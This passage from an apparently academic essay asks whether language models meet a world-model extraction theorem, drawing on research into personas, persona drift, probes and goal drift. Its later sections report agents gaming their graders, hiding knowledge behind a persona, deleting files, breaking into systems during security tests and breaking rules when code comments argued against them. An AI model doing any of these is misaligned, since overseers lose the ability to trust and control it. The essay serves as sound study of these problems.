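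The library comparison is a weaker objection to applying the theorem than it seems. A lookup table can satisfy the regret bound, and so in principle could a library with a very good index. The comparison is mostly about where the information came from. A model may bet well on how often payments time out because it learned from what engineers wrote about their systems, but extraction would still recover the probability. No such writing would exist for a randomly generated environment like the one Richens and colleagues used in their experiment, so a model could meet the bound there only by using information in the prompt or what it learns from its own actions.

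### Where role-play matters to the theorem

An actor who plays a grandmaster in real games and wins as often as a grandmaster has the same results, whatever the actor wants from the performance. The theorem is only about such results, so if a model enacts a character who reliably achieves whatever goal the prompt gives, the model's policy satisfies the regret bound and extraction works.

It also makes no difference that the skill seems to belong to the character. A novelist can call a character a chess genius, but the character's moves can be no better than those the novelist can find. janus similarly argues that a network can simulate agents of any skill level up to the limit of its own power. Shanahan and colleagues add that role-played actions have real effects once a model can send emails or use a bank account, so the difference between acting for oneself and pretending to starts to look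 "a little moot".

The objection has more force when the character changes between queries. In the earlier example with ten trials and p = 0.7, the best opening bet is "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7. Suppose the model usually plays a careful character who bets correctly, but the prompts for k = 7 and k = 8 always make it play a gambler who bets on the less likely outcome. The model then switches to "at most k" at k = 9, and the observer estimates p as 0.9. At k = 8 the gambler has a 15% chance of winning instead of 85%, so the system violates any reasonable regret bound. If the gambler appeared at random in a minority of runs, the estimate would remain 0.7, as it does with random misreading.

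A change of character does no harm if the new character bets just as well. The system could even succeed with characters who know nothing. For example, one could be an optimist who always bets on "more than k" and the other a pessimist who always bets on "at most k". If the prompts up to k = 6 bring out the optimist and the rest bring out the pessimist, every bet is optimal and extraction returns 0.7. Neither character's behaviour depends on p, so the information is in whatever selects them, as it is with Alice and Bob.

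That selection might be a coincidence, for example because larger numbers in the prompt sound gloomy. An observer could check by letting the model gather experience in a changed environment. With p = 0.4, the best switching point is k = 4. A system that still switched at 7 would bet on "more than 6" at k = 6 and win only about 5% of the time.

Role-play can also lower success directly. A model playing a novice may bet as a novice would, even if it would have bet better when playing an expert. Extraction would then recover, at best, the character's apparent beliefs, and a different prompt might yield different beliefs.

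The objection succeeds against anyone who concludes from the theorem that the model has aims or beliefs of its own. Richens and colleagues do not conclude this. The operating system view and the shoggoth view can both fit every bet the system makes in the test, but they differ on what, if anything, wants to win. They also make different predictions about situations outside the test, where a network with hidden goals might drop the prompted one, and a regret bound for one environment does not rule that out.

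### Candidates for the agent

When people say that a language model is or isn't a goal-conditioned agent, they may be referring to any of at least four things: the weights, a single conversation, the character, or the model together with its tools.

The weights are the numbers set by training. They stay the same from query to query, so they are the natural place to look for lasting knowledge. They are the main part of the theorem's policy, but they only determine probabilities for the next token. To get a policy, someone also has to choose how to sample tokens, how to express each goal in a prompt and which strings count as actions.

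With the prompt fixed, a single conversation usually shows how the system behaves under only one goal, whereas extraction compares choices under many. This is a drawback of Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply to the problem of instability. If each session is a separate agent with its own desires, then none of these agents need be goal-conditioned, and the collection of them satisfies the theorem. An observer could instead put all the queries into one conversation, but each choice would then become part of the history for the next, and the model might repeat or balance its earlier answers. Starting a new conversation for each goal avoids this by keeping the history the same.

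The character is a better candidate for what is pursuing the goal if the same character answers every query. We can then say that the Assistant takes goals from users and pursues them, which is how most people talk about Claude or ChatGPT. The regret bound still applies to what the system does, not to what the Assistant would ideally do, so if the network depicts a brilliant Assistant badly, the failures count. If a router switches between characters, no single character has the policy that the observer is testing.

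The model together with its tools fits the definition best, because only the two together turn a goal and a history into actions that change the environment. This combination includes the weights, the sampling settings, the standing instructions and the harness, all of which can affect success.

If the whole system is treated as the agent, the recovered world model may not be in the language model. For example, the language model might pass each goal to a planning program that stores a table of transition probabilities, then carry out the program's answer. The system could have a failure rate of zero, and extraction would return the program's table. To learn what the language model contributes, the observer would have to remove the program, or treat it as part of the environment, and run the queries again.

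## How an assigned persona changes competence and apparent beliefs

A prompt often gives a language model a persona c as well as a goal ψ. For example, "You are a cautious accountant. Sort these files by type" gives the persona first and then the goal. The model's next command may depend on both. The model is then a family of goal-conditioned policies π_c(a | h; ψ), one for each persona.

If the prompt names no persona, the wording of the goal and the conversation so far can still make some characters likelier than others. An observer who looks only at goals and actions sees a mixture:

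π(a | h; ψ) = Σ_c P(c | h, ψ) × π_c(a | h; ψ)

The mixture is a goal-conditioned policy, so the theorem applies to it if it meets the regret bound. If it doesn't, the extracted estimate can match none of the characters' beliefs. In the example with ten trials and p = 0.7, suppose the model can play an expert, who switches to "at most k" at k = 7, or a novice, who acts as if p were 0.3 and switches at k = 3. If the model plays the expert when k is at most 4 and the novice otherwise, it switches at k = 5, and the resulting estimate of 0.5 is neither character's belief.

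If the low values of k bring out the novice instead, the model bets on "at most k" at k = 3 and 4, goes back to "more than k" at 5 and 6, and returns to "at most k" at 7. The procedure in the proof by Richens and colleagues uses the first switch, which gives 0.3. Binary search, which they suggest as a faster alternative, would find the switch at 7 and give 0.7. An observer who tries every k would see the bets switch back and forth, which an optimal agent with one fixed belief about p would never do.

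Putting the same persona in every prompt removes most of this problem, but a persona can also change the goal. A user who writes "Answer as a ten-year-old would" wants a believable imitation of a child and may want a wrong answer. The interpretation map then has to specify whether the agent should win its bets or lose them as a child might.

### Assigned ages and identities in older models

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, kept the task fixed and varied the persona. In each game, Vicuna-13B, a small open model, received a prompt such as "If you were a 4-year-old" and chose ten times between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. It played 12,000 games at each of five persona ages from 2 to 20. Rewards rose with the persona's age up to 20 but did not change significantly between 20 and 60 in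 a further test.

To find out how the personas played, they fitted the model's choices to the formula

P(choose arm 1) = Φ(β₁V + β₂U)

V is the estimated difference in payout between the arms, U is the difference in uncertainty about them, and Φ converts the total into a probability. A larger β₁ means a stronger preference for the arm that has paid better, and a larger β₂ means a stronger preference for the arm the player knows less about. As the persona's age rose from 2 to 20, β₁ increased and β₂ decreased, much as psychologists have found in real children. A persona that explores differently also collects different evidence, so its age could affect what the model learns during a run as well as how it behaves.

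Other personas made models worse at questions they could otherwise answer. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave four models 19 identities, such as "a religious person", and tested them on 24 datasets in subjects like maths, law and medicine. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. Yet when asked directly, it answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability. In GPT-4-Turbo, 42% of the personas did significantly worse on at least one dataset, compared with 80% in the main version of ChatGPT-3.5. Telling ChatGPT-3.5 to avoid stereotypes barely helped.

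Refusals that cited the disability made up 58% of the errors under the physically disabled persona. The other errors were ordinary mistakes, which would do more harm in extraction because the observer can't distinguish a mistaken bet from any other bet. The observer can see that something has gone wrong in a refusal because it is neither of the two opening actions.

Part of the loss of accuracy may also come from an unclear goal. Gupta and colleagues used three persona instructions, one of which told the model to give answers that mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", but they scored the answers only on correctness. The stereotypes are false, so the model had no good reason to answer worse, but it may have been trying to imitate the persona rather than answer correctly.

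### Whether newer models still show these effects

Effects like these seem much weaker in newer models, at least on questions with one right answer. Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, gave three models 15 personas from different economic backgrounds and 28 maths questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question correctly under every persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% with personas from poor backgrounds and 91% with personas from wealthy ones, the opposite of the pattern among real students. A test with 45 personas confirmed this difference.

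The questions were too easy to reveal small losses in the two models with perfect scores, and Suresh didn't test the identities that had caused the largest losses in ChatGPT-3.5. The personas still affected all three models, which expressed different preferences about risk, careers and how to spend a windfall depending on the background they were given. Caution shouldn't affect the bets in extraction, because each bet can only be won or lost, and even a cautious agent does best by taking the one more likely to win.

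Newer models may be too competent for some of their roles. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real fifth-graders answered 68.7% of reading questions correctly. GPT-5.4, told to act as a fifth-grader, scored 97.4%, and Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 98.5%. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes the general difficulty as getting a model to "unknow" things. It reports that models without post-training reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. A prompt that states a false belief, such as "you think this works three times in ten", would probably be much easier to follow than one that only describes a child.

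The evidence that expert personas improve performance is mixed. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested 12 personas on six models, including the small models Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks graded by another model, expert personas improved writing and information extraction but made coding worse.

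One of Hu and colleagues' examples involves the kind of reasoning that extraction relies on. Asked for the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, Mistral-7B correctly gave 35/36 without a persona. When told it was a maths expert, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona text shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. In two models trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning, almost any persona improved the grades for reasoning, coding and science, which suggests that the extra text mattered more than the claimed expertise. In response, they trained a model to use a persona only where it helps. Their results show that the problem persists in some models still in use, but not how large it is in the leading ones.

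A persona could also affect how a model weighs evidence. People often engage in motivated reasoning: they judge information by whether it supports a conclusion they already favour. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four political studies with ten models that had no assigned persona, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern. Given this baseline, if a model favours convenient evidence only after it receives a political identity, the identity is the likely cause. In extraction, a character who reasons this way might dismiss observations that point to a high p and keep betting as if p were low.

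### Personas that drift

Even a suitable persona may not last. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself and drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one proposed explanation is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows.

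Some newer models also drift from their original persona. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found large drift in some and small drift in others. A model's family did not predict how much it drifted. The drift mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, so it is not direct evidence that they became worse at coding. Replacing the long transcript with a summary did not reliably restore the original persona, but repeating the instruction did.

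Drift should interfere little with extraction, because the observer records only the opening action. A goal with 1,000 trials could take a language model many thousands of commands, and by the end the character may have stopped returning to state s. If this makes the agent give up in some runs, regardless of which bet it placed, its failure rate rises, as it does with random misreading, but its opening bets stay the same. Drift is a bigger problem if the observer puts all the queries into one conversation, because the persona may then change from one value of k to the next.

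### Measuring the persona inside the network

Interpretability methods could help an observer check whether c has changed without relying on the bets. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method and applies it to two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. For a trait such as sycophancy, the method prompts a model to respond with and without the trait, then calculates the difference in the network's activity, called the persona vector.

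Adding the vector for "evil" to a model's activations made it talk about unethical acts, which is good evidence that the vector influences behaviour. The vectors also become active before a response begins, so an observer could compare how active they are across the prompts from k = 0 to k = 10 before the model places a bet. But the main vectors are for evil, sycophancy and making things up, and a character could be wrong about p without showing any of these traits.

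Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped differences between whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded the average activity for each. In all three models, the largest difference was between fantastical characters and evaluators and consultants. The default Assistant was very near the evaluators and consultants. They define the Assistant axis as the default Assistant's average activity minus the average over the other characters. This is the direction mentioned earlier that exists before post-training.

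Shifting a network's activity along the axis changes how fully the model takes on a role. When instructed to be an economist, Qwen normally still identified itself as a language model from Alibaba. After a shift away from the Assistant end of the axis, it claimed to come from São Paulo.

The same team tracked the models' positions on the axis through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, and moved away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own consciousness. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. These results fit poorly with the drift that *ContextEcho* found in coding, although *ContextEcho* used long sessions, different models and a different measure.

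To keep a model near the Assistant end, they applied a rule called activation capping at several layers of the network:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity at one layer rather than a history, v is the axis and τ is a threshold. If the activity along the axis falls below τ, the rule raises it to τ; otherwise it changes nothing. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. An observer could use capping to keep the persona steadier during extraction, but the result would describe the capped system.

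*The Assistant Axis* does not cover frontier models or models trained to reason at length. Different characters can also have nearly the same position on the axis. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Two characters at the same position could likewise place different bets.

### Recovering what a character appears to believe

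Suppose the prompts always bring out the novice, who acts as if p were 0.3 when it is really 0.7. The table shows the novice's bets in the ten-trial example.

| k | Novice's bet | Chance of winning if p were 0.3 | Actual chance of winning | Best achievable chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than k | 0.62 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| 3 | at most k | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 4 | at most k | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
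| 5 | at most k | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | at most k | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | at most k | >0.99 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The novice switches at k = 3, so extraction returns 0.3. At that point, its actual chance of winning is about 1% when 99% is achievable, so its failure rate is 0.99. With ten trials, Theorem 1 allows an error of more than 1, so it guarantees nothing about the real environment. The estimate still accurately describes what the novice appears to believe.

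This situation calls for the version of the theorem, mentioned earlier, in which Richens and colleagues judge the agent by its own world model M. They calculate every probability in the regret bound with M:

P_M(success at ψ under π) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best achievable P_M(success at ψ))

The rest of the theorem, including the error bound, stays the same. By this standard the novice's failure rate is zero, because every bet it makes is the best one if p is 0.3. A δ above zero now means the agent's actions are inconsistent with its model, for example because it plans badly. False beliefs no longer raise δ.

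The original theorem proves that the agent has a world model. This version assumes it, so it can't be evidence that a language model has one. It still assumes less than Savage's theorem, since the observer needs only the action that the agent picks for each goal, not a preference order over all the available actions. But all the bets must come from the same M, so the persona, or at least its belief about p, must stay the same throughout.

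Success rates can't confirm that the agent acts on M, since the novice is perfectly consistent and still loses. The observer can instead test for consistency, for example by extracting the probability of landing in s′ and, separately, of landing anywhere else. The novice should give 0.3 and 0.7. A character who just likes to bet on low numbers of successes would give low estimates for both, which would sum to well under 1.

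Even consistent bets don't show that the network itself has the false belief, because it could make the same bets by representing the true probability and lowering it to suit the novice. Similarly, a crime writer who knows who the murderer is can write a detective who suspects the wrong person.

### Feigned ignorance

A persona that plays ignorant can therefore hide knowledge from extraction, so its poor results don't show that the knowledge is missing. Good results are much harder to fake. A player who knows nothing about p and picks one of the eleven possible switching points at random has a one in eleven chance of being right, and about a one in 160,000 chance of being right on all of five unrelated transitions. An agent that keeps succeeding across many transitions must get the information from somewhere, though the source may be a tool or whatever selects its characters.

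Consistent failure can also reveal knowledge. At k = 5, the novice wins only 15% of the time, while choosing bets by coin toss would win half the time. If a character did this badly for many transitions with very different probabilities, the most likely explanation would be that some part of the system was using knowledge of the right bets to avoid them. To hide knowledge well, a character has to choose bets in a way that is unrelated to the true probabilities, for instance at random.

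An observer who suspects that a persona is hiding information can request the same bets without it. If the switch moves from k = 3 to k = 7, at least one of the two policies reflects a wrong value of p, and the observer can find out which by running both and comparing their results. Over 20 runs at k = 5, the model should win about 17 times without the persona and 3 times with it. This result would show that the system had the information about p all along, provided that both versions began with the same history. If the switch stays at 3 and the bets keep losing, the model may lack the information, or it may still be acting as the novice.

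A role can also change the network's activity. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's activity, to tell true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. Their first probe gave reversed results when they told the model it was "opposite day" and it should answer everything wrongly. They then trained a version that stayed accurate under that instruction.

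Even the improved probe failed in some role-play conversations. In one, the model's character talked about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end, the probe classified false answers about the conversation's topic as true and true ones as false, though it remained largely accurate on basic science. The effect was much weaker when similar content was clearly labelled as a science fiction story. A probe for p that works in ordinary conversation might therefore return the novice's 0.3, so researchers would need to test it on characters whose false beliefs they had chosen.

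## Whether language models pursue the prompted goal fully and exclusively

A model can understand its prompt, know how likely each outcome is and keep the same persona, and still not do its best. It may stop checking too early, drift towards a goal that isn't in the prompt, or refuse. The failure rate δ doesn't distinguish these cases from inability, because it compares an agent's success with the best that any agent could achieve. The theorem holds without the distinction, but it matters for explaining why a model misses the regret bound. A different prompt may help a model that isn't trying hard, but probably not one that lacks the ability.

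### Effort measured against ability

Everitt and colleagues compare a model's results with what the same model could achieve if it used all its relevant capabilities. Their measure of goal-directedness is

(actual return − random return) / (return with full use of capabilities − random return)

The return is the score on a task, and the random return is the score from choosing actions at random. The measure is 1 for a model that uses all its capabilities and 0 for one that does no better than chance. A value above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's capabilities.

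In their tower-building task, the blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them any number of times with a tool whose typical error is a tenth of the block's height. With four blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model's measurements are accurate enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but the towers it builds average only 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

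To find the figure that corresponds to 16.8 in this example, they first had each model estimate one block's height as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. A model that measures inaccurately but does its best can therefore score 1 and still have a high δ.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models weren't fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks themselves. All eight took fewer measurements per block when estimation was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably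 measure again, and then built a suboptimal tower anyway.

This kind of half-hearted pursuit directly raises δ. Suppose an agent's success depends on picking the taller of two blocks, which are 8 and 9 cm tall. Measuring each block once identifies the taller one about 80% of the time, and measuring each four times does so about 95% of the time. The agent could get arbitrarily close to certainty by measuring more, so its failure rate is about 0.2 if it stops after one measurement of each block and about 0.05 if it stops after four.

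Long conversations can make models less accurate, which might have explained the results even if the models were trying fully. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models usually did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did not.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly taller towers when its system prompt told it to "really go for it" and shorter ones when the prompt told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, its towers were well below the height that its measuring skill allowed.

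The measure relies on the assumption that small tasks need less motivation than large ones, so that a model shows its full ability on the small ones. If a model also makes less than its full effort on the small tasks, the measure overstates its goal-directedness. The measure could also understate goal-directedness if a model can measure well but doesn't realise how much accuracy the tower requires. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, which makes such a misunderstanding less likely but doesn't rule it out.

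Their results may be less discouraging for extraction than they look. The agent's first action is its bet, so it cannot take measurements after it receives the goal and has to think carefully about what it already knows. The closest task in the study gave the models all the heights and asked them to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Several models were fully goal-directed on this task, although some needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

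Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before acting, but these often made up the environment's responses, which made them hard to test systematically. Later research on newer models has mostly examined narrower aspects of goal pursuit, such as distraction and drift.

### Keys without doors

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested whether gpt-oss-20b heads for the goal square in grid worlds or just follows habits that usually lead there. The researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't make a grid harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance over 300 pairs of grids.

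This test could miss a simple habit, such as a preference for moving right. If the goals lay in all directions, the habit would help in some grids and hurt in others, and the average might not change. Better evidence against such habits is that every move the model made in grids without obstacles was optimal, though in mazes only about two thirds of its moves were.

The grids with keys, described earlier, show distraction more clearly. The model reliably fetched a key it needed, but it also picked up a useless one in 17% of runs. Whether this affects δ depends on the goal. If the goal is only to reach the square, the detours barely affect δ, because the model still nearly always got there. But the prompt also asked for the fewest steps. If success requires a shortest route and every pickup was a detour, the failure rate is at least 0.17.

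The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and that the prompt didn't fully suppress this association. The prompt may also be partly responsible, because it explained how keys and doors work and, even for grids with no door, included an emphasised reminder to pick up the key before opening a door.

In another grid, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A preference between equally good routes can't raise the failure rate. The model succeeded slightly less often with the key present than in otherwise identical grids without it (71.4% against 75.5%), but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

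### Goals and plans inside the network

The same researchers trained a probe on the network's activity to guess what was in each cell of the grid, and it was right about 70% of the time. It found the goal cell in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the grid's size, but often marked neighbouring cells as the goal too. Its best guess at the goal's position was on average less than two steps off, even in the largest grids. The network therefore seems to represent roughly where the goal is.

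Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves from its activity. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time using activity from just before the model began its written reasoning, and 66.5% of the time using activity from just after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Longer plans were harder to recover. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected by chance. The map of the grid became harder to decode after the reasoning, possibly because the network had shifted from representing the layout to representing the next step.

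These probes can help distinguish weak pursuit from false beliefs. On average, 58% of the moves that were not optimal in the real grid would have been optimal if the map recovered by the probe were correct. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid. They may be right, but some of these moves must fit the recovered map by coincidence, because there are only four possible moves and a wrong one will often fit a slightly different map. At every grid size, the real grid matched the model's moves at least as well as the recovered map did.

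If their conclusion holds, the model resembles the novice in the betting example, who plays perfectly given their beliefs but still loses. It would have a high failure rate in the real environment but a lower one when judged by its own world model.

The probes show that the information is present in the model, but they don't show that the model uses it where the probes read it. The researchers also replaced the model's internal activity in one run with activity from another run in which the agent or the goal was in a different position. Replacing the activity in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while replacing it in all layers at once always did.

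### Drift during long tasks

In tasks longer than navigating a small grid, a model may pursue its goal well at first and then gradually stop, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. A model bought and sold shares each quarter, and its system prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails from stakeholders pushed it towards the other goal but never told it to switch.

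The main drift score compares a run in which people pressure the model with one in which nobody does. A model that puts 80% of its available money into shares that fit its goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, scores 0.2. Under a prompt that simply stated the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Under the emissions goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell greatly when the prompt included a few extra sentences telling the model that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

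The models did worse in a second experiment, where they had to pursue profits for a while as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions. The longer they had pursued profits, the more they drifted. They were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens.

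Distance from the prompt does not seem to explain most of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that models imitate the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

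*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a firmly worded prompt. These models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction.

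Some of this apparent drift was due to an unclear instruction. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. The effect was also much weaker in a simulated emergency department, where the model only had to put patients in order.

Another of their experiments comes close to the definition of a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | h; ψ), because it changes the goal while keeping the history. After a model had pursued profits for 15 quarters, the researchers edited its original system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, though Claude usually switched when it could reason first. With that history, changing the goal input had almost no effect on the two models' behavior, so their failure rate for the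 new goal was close to 1. In a fresh conversation, both could follow the goal they received.

Extraction can avoid this problem by starting a new conversation for each bet, but the regret bound still covers everything that happens afterwards. If an agent abandons its goal in one trial out of 1,000, it completes a series of 1,000 trials only about 37% of the time. To keep δ below 0.5 over the series, it could abandon its goal in at most about 7 trials out of 10,000, even if it made no other mistakes.

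### Aims that come from training

Post-training also gives models general tendencies, such as being helpful, avoiding harm and keeping answers short, which can compete with the prompted goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model trained to finish promptly may have a reason not to measure blocks many times. They compare this to people and animals, who always weigh an explicit goal against background goals like saving energy.

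A second aim affects the regret bound only where it lowers the agent's chance of success. Suppose an agent in the betting example values opening with action b, perhaps because b is shorter to write, as much as an increase of w in its chance of winning. It will open with b unless a's chance of winning is higher by more than w. With ten trials and p = 0.7, the chances at k = 7 are 0.62 for a and 0.38 for b, so a preference weaker than about 0.23 changes none of the bets.

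If w is 0.3, the agent switches at k = 8 and the observer estimates p as 0.8. With 1,000 trials, the same preference would delay the switch by only about six steps, and the observer would estimate p as 0.706. The agent's shortfall can still be large on bets near the switch. On the opening bet, it can be as high as 2w/(1 + w), which is 0.46 for w = 0.3. The observer can thus estimate p nearly correctly even when the agent's second aim often makes it choose the worse bet.

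The drift experiments give some evidence that trained aims affect behaviour. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. For instance, an email about how the fund could help pensioners was more effective than a blunt demand for profits. In a separate test by Menon and colleagues, the user directly contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini always followed the system prompt, while the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Menon and colleagues suggest these models may have been trying to help the user, or may have noticed that someone was testing them.

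Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested trained values more directly. Coding agents worked through 12 programming requests under a standing rule, such as to export user records without anonymising them. In some runs, comments in the code argued for breaking the rule. GPT-5 mini never broke the export rule without these comments, but broke it almost every time with them. When the rule instead required anonymisation and the comments argued against it, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always obeyed the rule, but the comments persuaded Grok Code Fast 1 to break it.

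This asymmetry suggests that some models care about privacy independently of the prompt, although the comments on the two sides may not have been equally convincing. The strongest comment in favour of privacy was an announcement that outside auditors had found a critical violation and that the company's lawyers expected large fines. An employee who read this might also stop exporting personal data, assuming the boss would want that. Some of this drift could be good judgement if the prompt is only evidence of what the user wants, but it still counts as failure if the observer defines the goal as following the rule.

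Refusal is the most extreme case of a competing aim. A model that always refuses an achievable goal has a failure rate of 1 for that goal, and therefore for any set of goals that contains it. Refusing an impossible goal does not raise the failure rate, because no agent could have done better.

A model's refusal can depend on where it encounters the harmful content. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, asked agents to copy the contents of a text file into a comment on someone's post. The file contained a death threat. They report that agents refuse when the threat is in the instruction but post it when it is in the file. The requested result is the same in both cases, so a single formal goal can have a failure rate near 0 under one prompt and 1 under another. An interpretation map would need to specify which prompt the observer uses.

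The simplest way to avoid refusals during extraction is to choose harmless actions. A model might refuse to bet on how often a guessed password works, but it probably won't refuse to bet on moves in a grid.

### Aiming at the score

Reinforcement learning rewards a model when a grader, such as an automatic check, approves its work. The model may therefore learn to aim for approval, which usually but not always requires doing the task. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, METR (2026) and Redwood Research investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scoring worked.

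An agent that aims at its score can meet the regret bound as long as the score and the goal agree. In the betting example, suppose a counter records how many trials succeed, and the agent believes it can edit the counter. It then expects to win either bet at any k from 0 to 9, so it has no reason to think about p. If it always opens with a, its real chance of winning at k = 5 is 15%, although it could achieve 85%. Its failure rate is high by the true count, but its recorded score may be perfect. An observer who relies on the counter would see an agent that never loses and conclude that p is 0.

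A grader's mistakes do less harm if the agent can't predict or influence them. If the counter occasionally misses a success, an agent that aims at the recorded score will bet as if p were slightly lower, and the estimate will be off by about the same amount.

### Pursuit that goes too far

Models can also pursue a prompted goal more single-mindedly than the user would like. Shayegani and colleagues call this blind goal-directedness, and built 90 computer tasks in which a sensible assistant would stop, check or object. In one, the user asks the agent to protect confidential files by changing their permissions to a setting that gives everyone full access. In another, the agent has to tidy a folder by running the right one of two scripts. Agents often guessed from the scripts' names and ran the one that deleted all the files.

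Across nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, agents showed this kind of intention in 80.8% of tasks on average and fully carried it out in 41.3%. The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Two small models carried out their intentions least often, but only because they were less capable. Prompts that told agents to consider safety and context, or to pause and reflect before acting, reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

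In more serious cases outside such benchmarks, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic found in September 2026 that the models had acted recklessly in pursuit of their assigned tasks, and it found no evidence that they had other goals.

Excessive pursuit does not violate the regret bound, which depends only on whether the agent achieves the goal as written. An agent that exposes the files has succeeded if the goal was to set their permissions, but failed if it was to protect them. One of the impossible tasks was to create a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a much smaller disk. Agents that kept trying sometimes damaged the disk so badly that the computer would no longer start. Since no agent could have succeeded, they satisfied the bound as well as an agent that declined. A user can add prohibitions to the goal, as in "sort these files without deleting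 any", but only for harms that the user has thought of.

An agent that pursues strange requests without objection makes extraction easier, because it will place bets that a more thoughtful agent might question. But an agent with too much control over the outcomes can make its bets uninformative. If the trials run on a program that the agent can rewrite, it could make all ten succeed or all ten fail, and so win either bet at any k from 0 to 9. Its failure rate on those bets would be zero, but an observer would learn nothing about p from its choices. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the transition probabilities stay fixed, so an observer would have to prevent the agent from changing the program.

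## Whether competence across prompted tasks is competence across goals

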